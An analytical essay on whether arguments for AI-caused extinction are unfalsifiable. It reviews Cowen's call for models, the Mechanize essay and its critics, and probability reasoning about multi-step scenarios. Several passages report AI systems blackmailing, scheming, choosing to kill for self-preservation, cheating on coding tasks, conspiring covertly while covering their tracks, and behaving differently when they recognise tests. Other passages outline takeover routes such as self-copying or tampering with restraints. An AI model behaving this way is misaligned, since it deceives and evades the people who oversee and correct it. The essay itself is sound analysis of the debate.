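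All this goes some way towards answering the complaint for the early steps, where an AI system evades its overseers. Much less of it covers the later steps, in which people die. (The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested one reason for the gap, which is that a fully convincing recipe would itself be dangerous.)

### Whether anyone can put it into a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen admitted that he had published plenty of purely verbal arguments himself, but thought this one needed a model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and he thought they should be applied to competition between AIs and people before drawing such an extreme conclusion.

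Cowen made the demand more broadly on the podcast EconTalk a few weeks later. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) introduced the interview by saying that the "worriers" need a more convincing case and are too ready to give the state more power. In the main passages, reproduced in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he said he had asked well-informed people for any mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. He noted that epidemics and climate change have many such models, which researchers test against data and whose assumptions people can inspect and judge. After about twenty years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done".

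One reader replied to the challenge with a story about ground sloths. In it, somebody claims ten million years ago that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals live on different continents, a sloth can crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there is no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The claim turns out to be right, but anyone defending it at the time would have to make up speculative stories about chimpanzees inventing weapons.

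The story shows that a warning can be true without a model behind it. But the imaginary forecaster had no good reason to be 80% sure, and could have told equally good stories about many species that never invented anything. Cowen could accept the story and still ask why Hendrycks was so confident.

Another reader proposed modelling the smaller question of whether a self-improving AI would improve explosively. In the computer game Factorio, players use the ore from mining machines to build more mining machines, whose number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, can also produce a better version of itself, but nobody expects it to improve explosively.

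We can write the difference as a simple equation. Let *I* be an AI's ability to improve AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *c* is a positive constant and *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If *k* is 1, ability grows by the same percentage every month. If *k* is below 1, the percentage shrinks as the AI improves. If *k* is above 1, the percentage rises, and on paper ability becomes infinite within a finite time, although some physical limit would intervene first. Much of the argument about a sudden leap to superintelligence is about the value of *k*, and the equation can't supply it.

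The reader offered $300 for a proper model and suggested checking that it didn't imply a self-improving AI should have eaten everyone in 1982. The example is a joke, but the check is a fair way to test a model against data.

Someone else did build a preliminary simulation. In it, AI systems become better aligned at first, but alignment collapses once they can deceive people better than people can oversee them. The builder called the simulation too simple to be strong evidence, and reported that Cowen agreed. The collapse follows from the assumption that deception will overtake oversight, which a sceptic would dispute.

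Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why a better model is so hard to make. They consider the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", will lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a model must contain before it could tell us anything. If somebody argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't settle the matter. In the same way, a model for testing the extinction hypothesis would need at least these features:

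- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be ready-made labels. If the AI simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the model has left out the difficulty of specifying what we want.
- The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

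The model must also be a real attempt to represent reality, and a rigorous proof requires experts to be able to work out the AI's best strategy for a given goal. Each realistic feature added to the model makes that strategy harder to work out. Simple games can be solved mathematically but lack most of the features on the list, and nobody can solve the real world, which has them all. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

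This weakens Cowen's demand, because we would expect to have no good model even if the danger were large. It does not justify a high estimate of the danger. The hypothesis also concerns only goals that an AI pursues to the extreme, with unlimited power to optimise, and Kovarik and colleagues note that such power may not be achievable. They are more hopeful about splitting the problem into parts and modelling each one separately.

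Cowen had gone further in an earlier post, arguing that nobody can foresee how AI will turn out and that existential risk is a distant possibility. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being completely uncertain about something doesn't make it safe. Cowen made a better point in the same post, that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who talk about the future for long enough tend to become gloomier. This is a reason to distrust the pessimism of a long discussion about AI risk, but we can't infer from it how large the risk is.

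### What *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is the fullest statement of the view that accounts of AI catastrophe are just theorising. All three have an interest in the outcome, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They begin the essay by complaining that critics say their work will destroy the world, and they treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard version of the case for extinction.

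As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, the book's thesis is that anything like today's training methods will produce systems with preferences very different from ours, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. This is a claim about existing training methods, so they expected evidence from existing models. In the chapter that makes the main argument, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens, more than 1,400 words about Mink and its makers, and almost no research.

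They found something closer to evidence in the book's online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list six observations supporting the theory that AI systems have "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote computer worms. In a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

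Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are things people do, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They argue that a theory of "human drives", in which models pick up our faults, explains the list better than a theory of alien drives.

In terms of probability, an observation *E* should change our odds between the two theories by a factor of

P(*E* | alien drives) / P(*E* | human drives).

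If both theories make blackmail equally likely, the ratio is 1, and the blackmail, however alarming, is not evidence for one over the other. If blackmail is twice as likely under human drives as under alien ones, even odds become two to one against alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think the ratio is below 1 for every item on the list, and they add that the bad behaviour is rare.

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's goals, because companies train models to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but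 nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

If hostile behaviour confirms the theory and friendly behaviour doesn't count against it, nothing we could see today would count against it. This is what Barnett and colleagues mean by "functionally unfalsifiable". They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. They say that the pair failed to foresee either language models or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way.

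The essay also attacks two steps in the reasoning. One is the comparison between training and evolution. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every numerical setting in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

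The other step is the claim that engineers get only one try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill us would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They say Microsoft is in that position today, since nobody can simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. During that period people could find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. Barnett and colleagues argue that OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without discovering any grand solution to alignment.

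### How people have replied to it

S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* goes through that essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. disputes the claim that AI's faults are all human, citing GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. The model developed a persona around them and had users post messages about it on Reddit, and some Claude models showed a similar fixation. Grok called itself MechaHitler after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and S.K. thinks almost no ordinary person would react that way. The spirals are the better example, because people rarely have this obsession and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted it.

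A different reply is that the distinction doesn't matter. When a user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called alien preferences a "red herring", because a single human with superhuman power would be dangerous too. Ordinary selfishness is enough reason to fear a dictator. Another reader objected that this replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one, since theirs relies on alien preferences. That is true of the book, but anyone making the general argument can use the replacement.

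S.K. also explains why nobody has caught an AI plotting to kill everyone. Current models couldn't survive without people or take over the world, so they would gain nothing by trying. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it concedes much of what Barnett and colleagues said. If we should expect no plots from today's models, finding none can't count against the theory, and the models' good behaviour can't reassure us either.

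Some readers on the forum rejected the demand for data. One argued that certain dangers follow logically from what a very capable system could do, and may not appear before such a system exists. People can reason their way to a danger they have not yet seen, but their premises still have to be true, and the disputed premises here concern what training does to real models.

The same thread contains the best answer to the point about evolution. Gradient descent adjusts every setting in a network, but it does so using a simple scoring rule and a standard update formula, which together would easily fit into a strand of DNA. Developers choose the scoring rule largely by trial and error. They can change any setting, but they don't know which ones to change to produce a particular motive, so they have much less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. S.K. adds that upbringing is less reliable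 than the lending example implies, because societies that condemn extramarital sex still have plenty of it.

On fixing problems as they arise, S.K. points to *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its models version by version and still ends up with a hostile one. A story can show how the process might fail, but citing it as evidence that the process will fail is generalising from fictional evidence. S.K. also mentions that *AI 2027* admits its story would be much more hopeful if AI systems kept doing most of their thinking in readable English, because researchers could then spot bad intentions. People can check whether each new model still does this.

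*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* is the most balanced of the replies. It accepts that the pessimists' position is hard to refute, because a pessimist who is shown that current models are well aligned can say that future ones will be different or that these ones are pretending. But it doesn't conclude that the pessimists are wrong. It also rejects Barnett and Erdil's suspicion that people who reach the same conclusion by many different arguments must be rationalising, since a young field can agree on a broad trend before it agrees on the details. It suggests that most people's estimates come from what they already believed, and asks the safety community for verifiable claims.

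### What would count as a test

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen similarly asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone.

A prediction can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things, and many obvious candidates fail this test. Yudkowsky warned that AI would exploit its instructions, but anyone familiar with the field could have predicted that a model would cheat on a coding task, whatever they thought about extinction. As one reader of the forum post recalled, researchers described the same behaviour in 1998. They had a program learn to ride a simulated bicycle, and rewarded it for heading towards a goal without penalising it for heading away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

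Fixing a fault can be equally uninformative. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies would probably get chatbot-induced psychosis under control through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Barnett and colleagues also expect companies to patch such problems, so if the psychosis stops, both sides will have predicted it correctly.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the points on which the two sides disagree. It uses a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree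 about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. Speakers also left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with a tenth of their factual ones.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. Still, if the finding is right, reports of new incidents will change few minds unless each side has said in advance what it expects. The sides could do this on at least three subjects.

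The first is *what kinds of fault appear*. If models inherit their motives from human writing, their faults should mostly be familiar, whereas if training produces alien drives, models should keep developing fixations that no one trained into them and that people rarely have. By 2026 there was evidence for each view. The spirals look alien, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face conspired on secret message boards and tried to cover their tracks, much as human criminals would. Neither side had specified beforehand which faults would count as alien, so each can cite the examples that fit its view.

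The second is *whether repairs keep up with ability*. Barnett and colleagues should expect serious misbehaviour to become rarer with each generation of models. Pessimists should expect developers to fix the visible faults while more capable models produce worse ones. Sloppy work won't show which side is right. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models are misaligned, partly because they oversell their work, and *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* attributes this to limited ability, but both expect today's faults to go away soon. Deliberate concealment is a better measure. The Hugging Face attack came after years of repairs, which counts against the more comfortable forecasts. But it also fits the middle period that Barnett and colleagues described, in which AI can resist control but can't take over, so the behaviour of later models will be better evidence than the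 attack.

The third is *how models behave when they think nobody is testing them*. If their good conduct is genuine, it shouldn't depend on this. S.K. believes that leading models can probably recognise tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, and the proportion of tests in which it did so fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to remark that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness caused some of the improvement. The training clearly changed the model's behaviour in tests, but it is harder to say how much it changed behaviour elsewhere, and this is still hard in 2026.

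### Untestable, untested, or testable too late

People use "unfalsifiable" for three different situations. In the first, a claim is *untestable in principle* because no possible observation could count against it, such as the claim that every AI is secretly hostile and will hide it perfectly for ever. We can ignore such a claim, since the world would look exactly the same whether it was true or false.

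Other claims are *not tested yet*, such as whether repairs keep up with ability. Claims about whether a model is hiding its goals may also belong in this group, because researchers could in principle learn to read those goals from its internal workings. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* mentions this possibility but describes it as a very high bar.

The central claim of the general argument can be tested only when it is too late. One way to find out whether a superintelligence that could kill everyone would do so is to build one and wait. People would eventually learn if the claim was false, but if it was true, there may be nobody left to accept it. Kovarik and colleagues observe that nobody should run this test without already being confident of the result, and that even indirect experiments usually require building more powerful AI.

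Scientists can't start a nuclear war to test whether the smoke would cool the planet, so they study fires, the spread of smoke and the climate separately. Similarly, researchers can already test the parts of the general argument that concern today's training methods, even if they can't test the whole argument.

Barnett and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that the danger itself can't be tested against evidence. But they have a good case against how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from current models, which comes close to being untestable in principle. In a reply to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, defended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against the charge of unfalsifiability, but conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

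The optimists have the same problem. They expect us to fix the faults as we find them. This has worked well with cars and planes, but no one has tried it on anything more intelligent than the people doing the fixing.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is far below the 95 to 99% that Alexander guesses Yudkowsky's institute would give. A reader of the forum post put the chance that any single being would dominate all others in the next ten years below 0.001%, and called this a guess. These estimates cover different events and periods, but using the same definitions would not make them agree.

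Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, see false precision in surveys that ask AI scientists when human-level AI will arrive. The answers are personal judgements about something unprecedented, but writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements, such as the objective probability found by repeatedly tossing a coin. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly accepts expert opinion as a guide where research is scarce, but not as a replacement for research.

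Narayanan and Kapoor explained the difficulty in more detail in a 2024 essay. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past cases, as an insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid. Extinction by AI has neither, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Some people have shown good judgement by making hundreds of forecasts and being right about as often as they said they would be. But those forecasts were about fairly ordinary events, and they don't show whether the same person can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

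In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3% and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The specialists knew more about AI and the forecasters had better track records, but we can't tell which mattered more. Talking doesn't seem to help much either. Koçak and colleagues mention a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement.

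Müller and Spielkamp also object to what people do with the numbers. If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future generations, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They add that forecasters may neglect dangers with longer chains of causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, for example, and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. (They acknowledge that it would take further research to show how common this bias is.)

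It is fair to criticise calculations that count future generations, but the case for precautions doesn't depend on them. A 10% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, though that figure is only as reliable as the 10% estimate.

Even a government that refuses to put a number on the danger of superintelligence has to decide whether to let companies build it, and in deciding it acts as though the danger either is or isn't small enough to accept. S.K. argues that nobody should build an AI with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. Most people would agree, and would still agree if the chance of genocide were 10% or 30%. This decision therefore needs only a rough estimate, good enough to distinguish a risk near 10% from one near 0.001%.

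Unfortunately, the guesses diverge most there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests starting with smaller quantities, by estimating how likely each promising method of controlling AI is to work. Forecasters could do something similar with the three subjects above. If Hubinger and the reader who wrote 0.001% both published forecasts about how next year's models will behave, other people could score those forecasts and would then have some reason to trust one forecaster more than the other on the forecasts that nobody can score.

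## Judging whether a dismissal is fair

Each step that people add to a warning to satisfy Steinberg gives Guerrero-Saade something else to call "sci-fi". But they are two people with different standards, and neither is responsible for the other's objections, so this doesn't show that sceptics change the rules whenever somebody is about to meet them.

A critic may dismiss accounts of AI catastrophe with too little detail as theorising and those with too much as science fiction. An account can satisfy this critic only if some amount of detail is neither too little nor too much. If no such amount exists, the critic will reject every account whatever it says, so the rejection is not evidence about the danger.

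Marcus made one complaint about Coxon and the other about the book, but he isn't contradicting himself if he thinks the book has the wrong details. A story can include many details about an AI's human helpers and few about how it keeps the power on. The easiest way to find out whether a critic wants different details is to ask for a rough description of an account that would pass. If the critic asks for an engineer's estimate of how long a data centre runs without people, others can try to provide one. A critic who can't think of any acceptable account is objecting to the conclusion, and should say which premise is wrong.

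Other critics want evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called Yudkowsky and Soares's case an extraordinary claim and complained that they supported it with a "daisy chain of thought experiments". More detail about Sable, the AI in their scenario, would not supply that evidence, so the reviewer can consistently reject both the general argument and the concrete scenario.

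In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differing standards of proof. He says some people want direct proof of catastrophe before they worry, while others, including himself, find simple models and rules of thumb worrying enough. Early climate science had the same problem. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Until then it was reasonable to ask for better evidence, but a mistake to treat its absence as proof that the planet would not warm.

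### What a wrong detail refutes

If every contract laboratory would refuse an AI's order for a virus, the invented scenario of March 2029 fails, but the general argument doesn't. If AI systems reliably acquire the goals their makers intend, both fail, because both assume that they don't. A critic who wants to refute the whole case should therefore dispute a claim that every version depends on.

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that offering a single scenario is risky because a reader can decide that one part sounds silly and use it to dismiss every danger. He noted that the book tries to prevent this by having Sable, the AI in its scenario, attempt several tactics at once, so that it doesn't matter which one works.

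Mowshowitz also picked out three "hard steps" that the story depends on. Sable's many copies have to work together towards one goal, Sable has to gain a large lead over all other AI systems, and people have to fail to work out what is happening in time to organise a response. An objection to any of these matters much more than an objection to the boyfriends, though Mowshowitz thought the best objection was to superintelligence arising at all.

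Sometimes a detail matters because nobody has thought of another way to complete a step. If biologists showed that Sable's cancer virus was impossible, a defender could suggest another way for Sable to stop depending on people. But if every replacement failed for the same reason, such as robots not yet being able to repair power stations, the problem would be with the step itself rather than the virus.

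### Multiplying the steps

The *conjunction rule* is the rule that several things together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

An AI-made epidemic that begins in October 2029 in forty cities can't be more probable than an AI-made epidemic. Each detail that could turn out otherwise makes a scenario less probable, even when it makes the scenario easier to picture. (People often judge the more detailed event to be the more probable one, as experiments have shown.)

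A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. The numbers in this and all later worked examples are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of the danger. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. With ten such steps, the chance is about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario will probably happen.

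People who write scenarios often admit that the details are unlikely to come true. In the online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call their story one possibility and not a prediction. They say that each choice in it may seem plausible by itself, but that it doesn't take many choices to make the particular path very unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, introducing a scenario on the blog *Cold Takes*, wrote that because he had made it concrete, its details were very unlikely to match the future.

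A sceptic can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver explained, in a column excerpted in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), that a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages gives this figure. The multiplication is correct, since 0.5<sup>6</sup> is a little under 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

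One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* points to a clearer sign that Silver's method was flawed. After Trump had passed the first four stages, the method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people who break an event into stages and multiply the probabilities tend to make three mistakes.

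They forget that each probability must assume the earlier stages have already happened. The correct formula for three stages is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) means the probability of B if A has happened. A Trump who had won the early contests was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and so more likely to win the later ones. Yudkowsky adds that this is hard to do well even for someone who knows the formula, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than experiencing one.

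People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its stages ignore other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities for each stage, because 95% sounds overconfident. A determined sceptic can always think of another stage, so anyone who won't go above 80% for each one can make almost any event look unlikely.

Small corrections to the probability at each stage make a large difference to the result. If Silver had given Trump a 70% chance at each stage instead of 50%, his overall estimate would have been 12%. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver’s later statement that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver blamed the habit of writing personal judgements as percentages without a statistical model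 behind them. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there was too little history to build a model, and there is even less for anyone multiplying guesses about superintelligence.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to calling it a fallacy to multiply the probabilities of successive stages. One recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely used this method. Others complained that the name lets people dismiss any list of stages without finding an error in it. They had a point, because multiplying is right when the conditional probabilities are right. To show that a sceptic's total is too low, a critic has to identify a step that deserves a higher probability or a route the sceptic left out.

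Dependence between steps can matter as much as the probability given to each one. Suppose somebody judges five steps separately and gives each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 33%. If they all depend on the same ability, so that an AI that can do one can do them all, it is 80%. The steps of the invented scenario are probably somewhere in between. An AI that could earn money under false names unnoticed would probably also be good at fooling a laboratory's managers, but skill at fraud wouldn't help it keep its servers running.

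### Adding up the routes

Even if a sceptic shows that one scenario has an 11% chance, the chance of AI catastrophe may be higher, because there may be other routes to it. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the chance that at least one happens is 65%. A person who correctly judged each of the ten improbable would still be wrong to expect safety.

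But routes to AI catastrophe are rarely independent. Suppose that all ten require AI systems to develop goals that nobody intended and to pursue them against us, and that the chance of this is 30%. If it happens, each route has a 10% chance as before. The total is then

0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195,

or about 20%. Adding more routes can never bring it above 30%, even if somebody thinks of a thousand. A critic who has a good argument against the shared premise can therefore ignore the length of the list.

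*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the total probability can also come out far too high if somebody lists many routes and slightly overestimates each one. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but a forecaster who puts each at 5% gets 40%. In practice, people seldom write the numbers down and just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which hides the overestimate.

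Soares has used an argument of this kind to explain why he put the chance of ruin above 90%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he told people who asked how he could be so sure humanity would hit such a narrow target that survival was the narrow target. He argued that we will die unless the world allows a cautious group enough time, researchers solve alignment, and the organisation that builds the system recognises a real solution and doesn't leak the technology.

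This is Silver's method applied to survival instead of the nomination, and it can go wrong in the same ways. Soares acknowledged the most important problem, which is that the requirements all depend partly on how competent humanity is, so our chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. If there were three requirements with a 40% chance each, the product would be about 6%. But if a competent humanity would meet all three and an incompetent one would meet none, the chance of survival would be 40%. Soares remained pessimistic because he thought humanity's competence was low, citing the American government's response to Covid. So the disagreement is largely about whether people would handle AI much better than they handled the pandemic.

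A reader called titotal noticed that Soares had not listed the premise that an early hostile AI would defeat us. Soares seemed to treat this as nearly certain. If its probability were only 30%, the probability of ruin through a hostile AI could not exceed 30%, however badly everything else went.

That limit doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. Nielsen complains that people who find a rogue AI implausible often conclude that AI poses no threat to our existence, though a machine that obeys its user could also do enormous harm. In the 1990s, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world. They had some scientific training, and the historian Charles Townshend writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. A similar group with a superintelligent adviser could ask it to design a virus. The plan would work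 only if the adviser's safeguards failed and the police and laboratories missed what the group was doing.

Starting from the outcome is one way to find routes that don't share the usual premise. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, for the United States or for humanity, and work out what could have caused this.

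### When a missing scenario is evidence

Critics sometimes say that somebody would have convincingly described a workable route to extinction by now if one existed. This is a good argument about most dangers, but for AI its strength depends on how likely a search was to find such a route.

Suppose that we start out 50% sure that a workable route exists. If one exists, a serious search has a 40% chance of producing an account that convinces competent people. If none exists, there is still a 5% chance, because experts can fall for a clever mistake. The search finds nothing. That had a 60% chance of happening if there was a route and a 95% chance if there wasn't, so the probability of a route is now

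(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39.

The failure to give a convincing account has lowered our estimate from 50% to 39%, so it is evidence against the danger, and people who give the warning should admit it. With these numbers, a convincing account would have raised the estimate to 89%, and they would certainly have wanted that to count in their favour.

Now suppose that people who discover a convincing route usually keep the dangerous parts to themselves, so that the chance of seeing a convincing account falls from 40% to 10%. Finding none then lowers the estimate only to 49%, because we would have expected to find none in either case.

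Repeated failures count for more if they are independent. Five independent searches of the first kind would lower the estimate to 9%, but five in which people withheld the dangerous parts would lower it only to 43%. Writers who have read one another's work, and who all know more about AI than about epidemics, are not searching independently, so their many unconvincing scenarios are weaker evidence than the number suggests. The evidence would be much stronger if virologists, power engineers and military planners had looked hard for a route to catastrophe, found none and reported honestly.

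### Three paradoxes of persuasion

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) described three "persuasion paradoxes" to explain why convincing accounts might be scarce even if the danger is real.

The most direct way to show that extinction is possible is to describe in detail how to cause it. But instructions that let almost anyone build a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would create the danger as well as prove it. People who take the danger seriously should therefore avoid giving the best evidence for it, and critics then dismiss what is left as vague. Nielsen sympathised with an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad, but thought the vagueness was something to "celebrate and preserve".

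A convincing argument tends to prevent what it predicts. If somebody around 1940 had published a convincing proof that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. As scientists came to understand climate change, people changed their behaviour, and Nielsen notes that renewable energy use had typically been growing by about 15% a year, compared with a few per cent at most for fossil fuels.

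*A route to catastrophe that we can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence.* If a human author can work out every step, a human could in principle have thought of the plan. The story leaves out anything that only a superintelligence could think of. Novelists have the same difficulty with characters who are much cleverer than they are, and Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that the wall isn't completely opaque, since a superintelligence couldn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics.

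Nielsen insists that all three hold whether the danger is real or "total baloney", so we can't use them to tell which it is. They explain why neither side has a conclusive argument, and they weaken some objections more than others.

People do hold back dangerous details. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design but would rather not explain it, because it was too simple. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs, so Taylor may have revealed too much even with that hint. But experts can sometimes describe a danger convincingly without making it much worse. For example, some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. They explained in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade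 our immune defences, and publicly gave up the work.

Secrecy is also a good reason to leave out the recipe for a virus, but not to leave out why an AI would want the virus, how the AI would escape notice, or who would run the power stations afterwards. Anyone can claim to have a secret argument, so the claim deserves more weight when independent experts have seen the details and agree that they would work. People believed Taylor because he had designed nuclear weapons.

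The paradox about prevention makes it harder to learn from past warnings. Critics often list predictions of doom that never came true, but some of those warnings may have been right. Nielsen mentions the hole in the ozone layer, which countries largely dealt with by agreeing to the Montreal Protocol. Other fears faded for different reasons, and a false alarm also ends without a disaster. Before counting a past warning as evidence for either side, we have to find out what people did about it and whether their actions prevented a disaster.

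The paradox about superhuman plans can become an excuse. When a critic finds a flaw in a scenario, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would have thought of something better. That may be true, but the same reply could defend any scenario. Nielsen's own discussion suggests limits to what intelligence can do alone. Clever physicists still had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson, and nobody could deduce from pure theory that our bodies use DNA. A critic can therefore ask what equipment and experiments an AI's plan would need, and the defender shouldn't answer by appealing only to the AI's intelligence.

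### The chess comparison

People who argue that a superintelligence would find some way to defeat us usually rely on a comparison with chess, where we can predict the loser without predicting the moves. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's fight with an advanced AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, and argued it was pointless to go into the details of how we would lose.

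But chess has fixed rules and a long record of past games, and a conflict with a superintelligence would have neither. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas an AI that people discovered early might have only a few rented servers to use against the world's armies.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur with a rating of about 1100 tested how much the pieces matter by playing Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated rating of 3549. (Magnus Carlsen's was 2853.) Based on the ratings, the amateur would win about one game in 1.3 million with equal pieces. The amateur then removed some of Stockfish's pieces.

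| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's result |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won about 90% of games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Won about 2%, after some 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

Without its queen, Stockfish lost to an amateur it should almost never lose to. The amateur played safely, exchanged pieces at every opportunity, and won with the extra queen. So a large enough advantage in resources can beat a very large advantage in skill, and Miles was wrong to treat the starting position as irrelevant.

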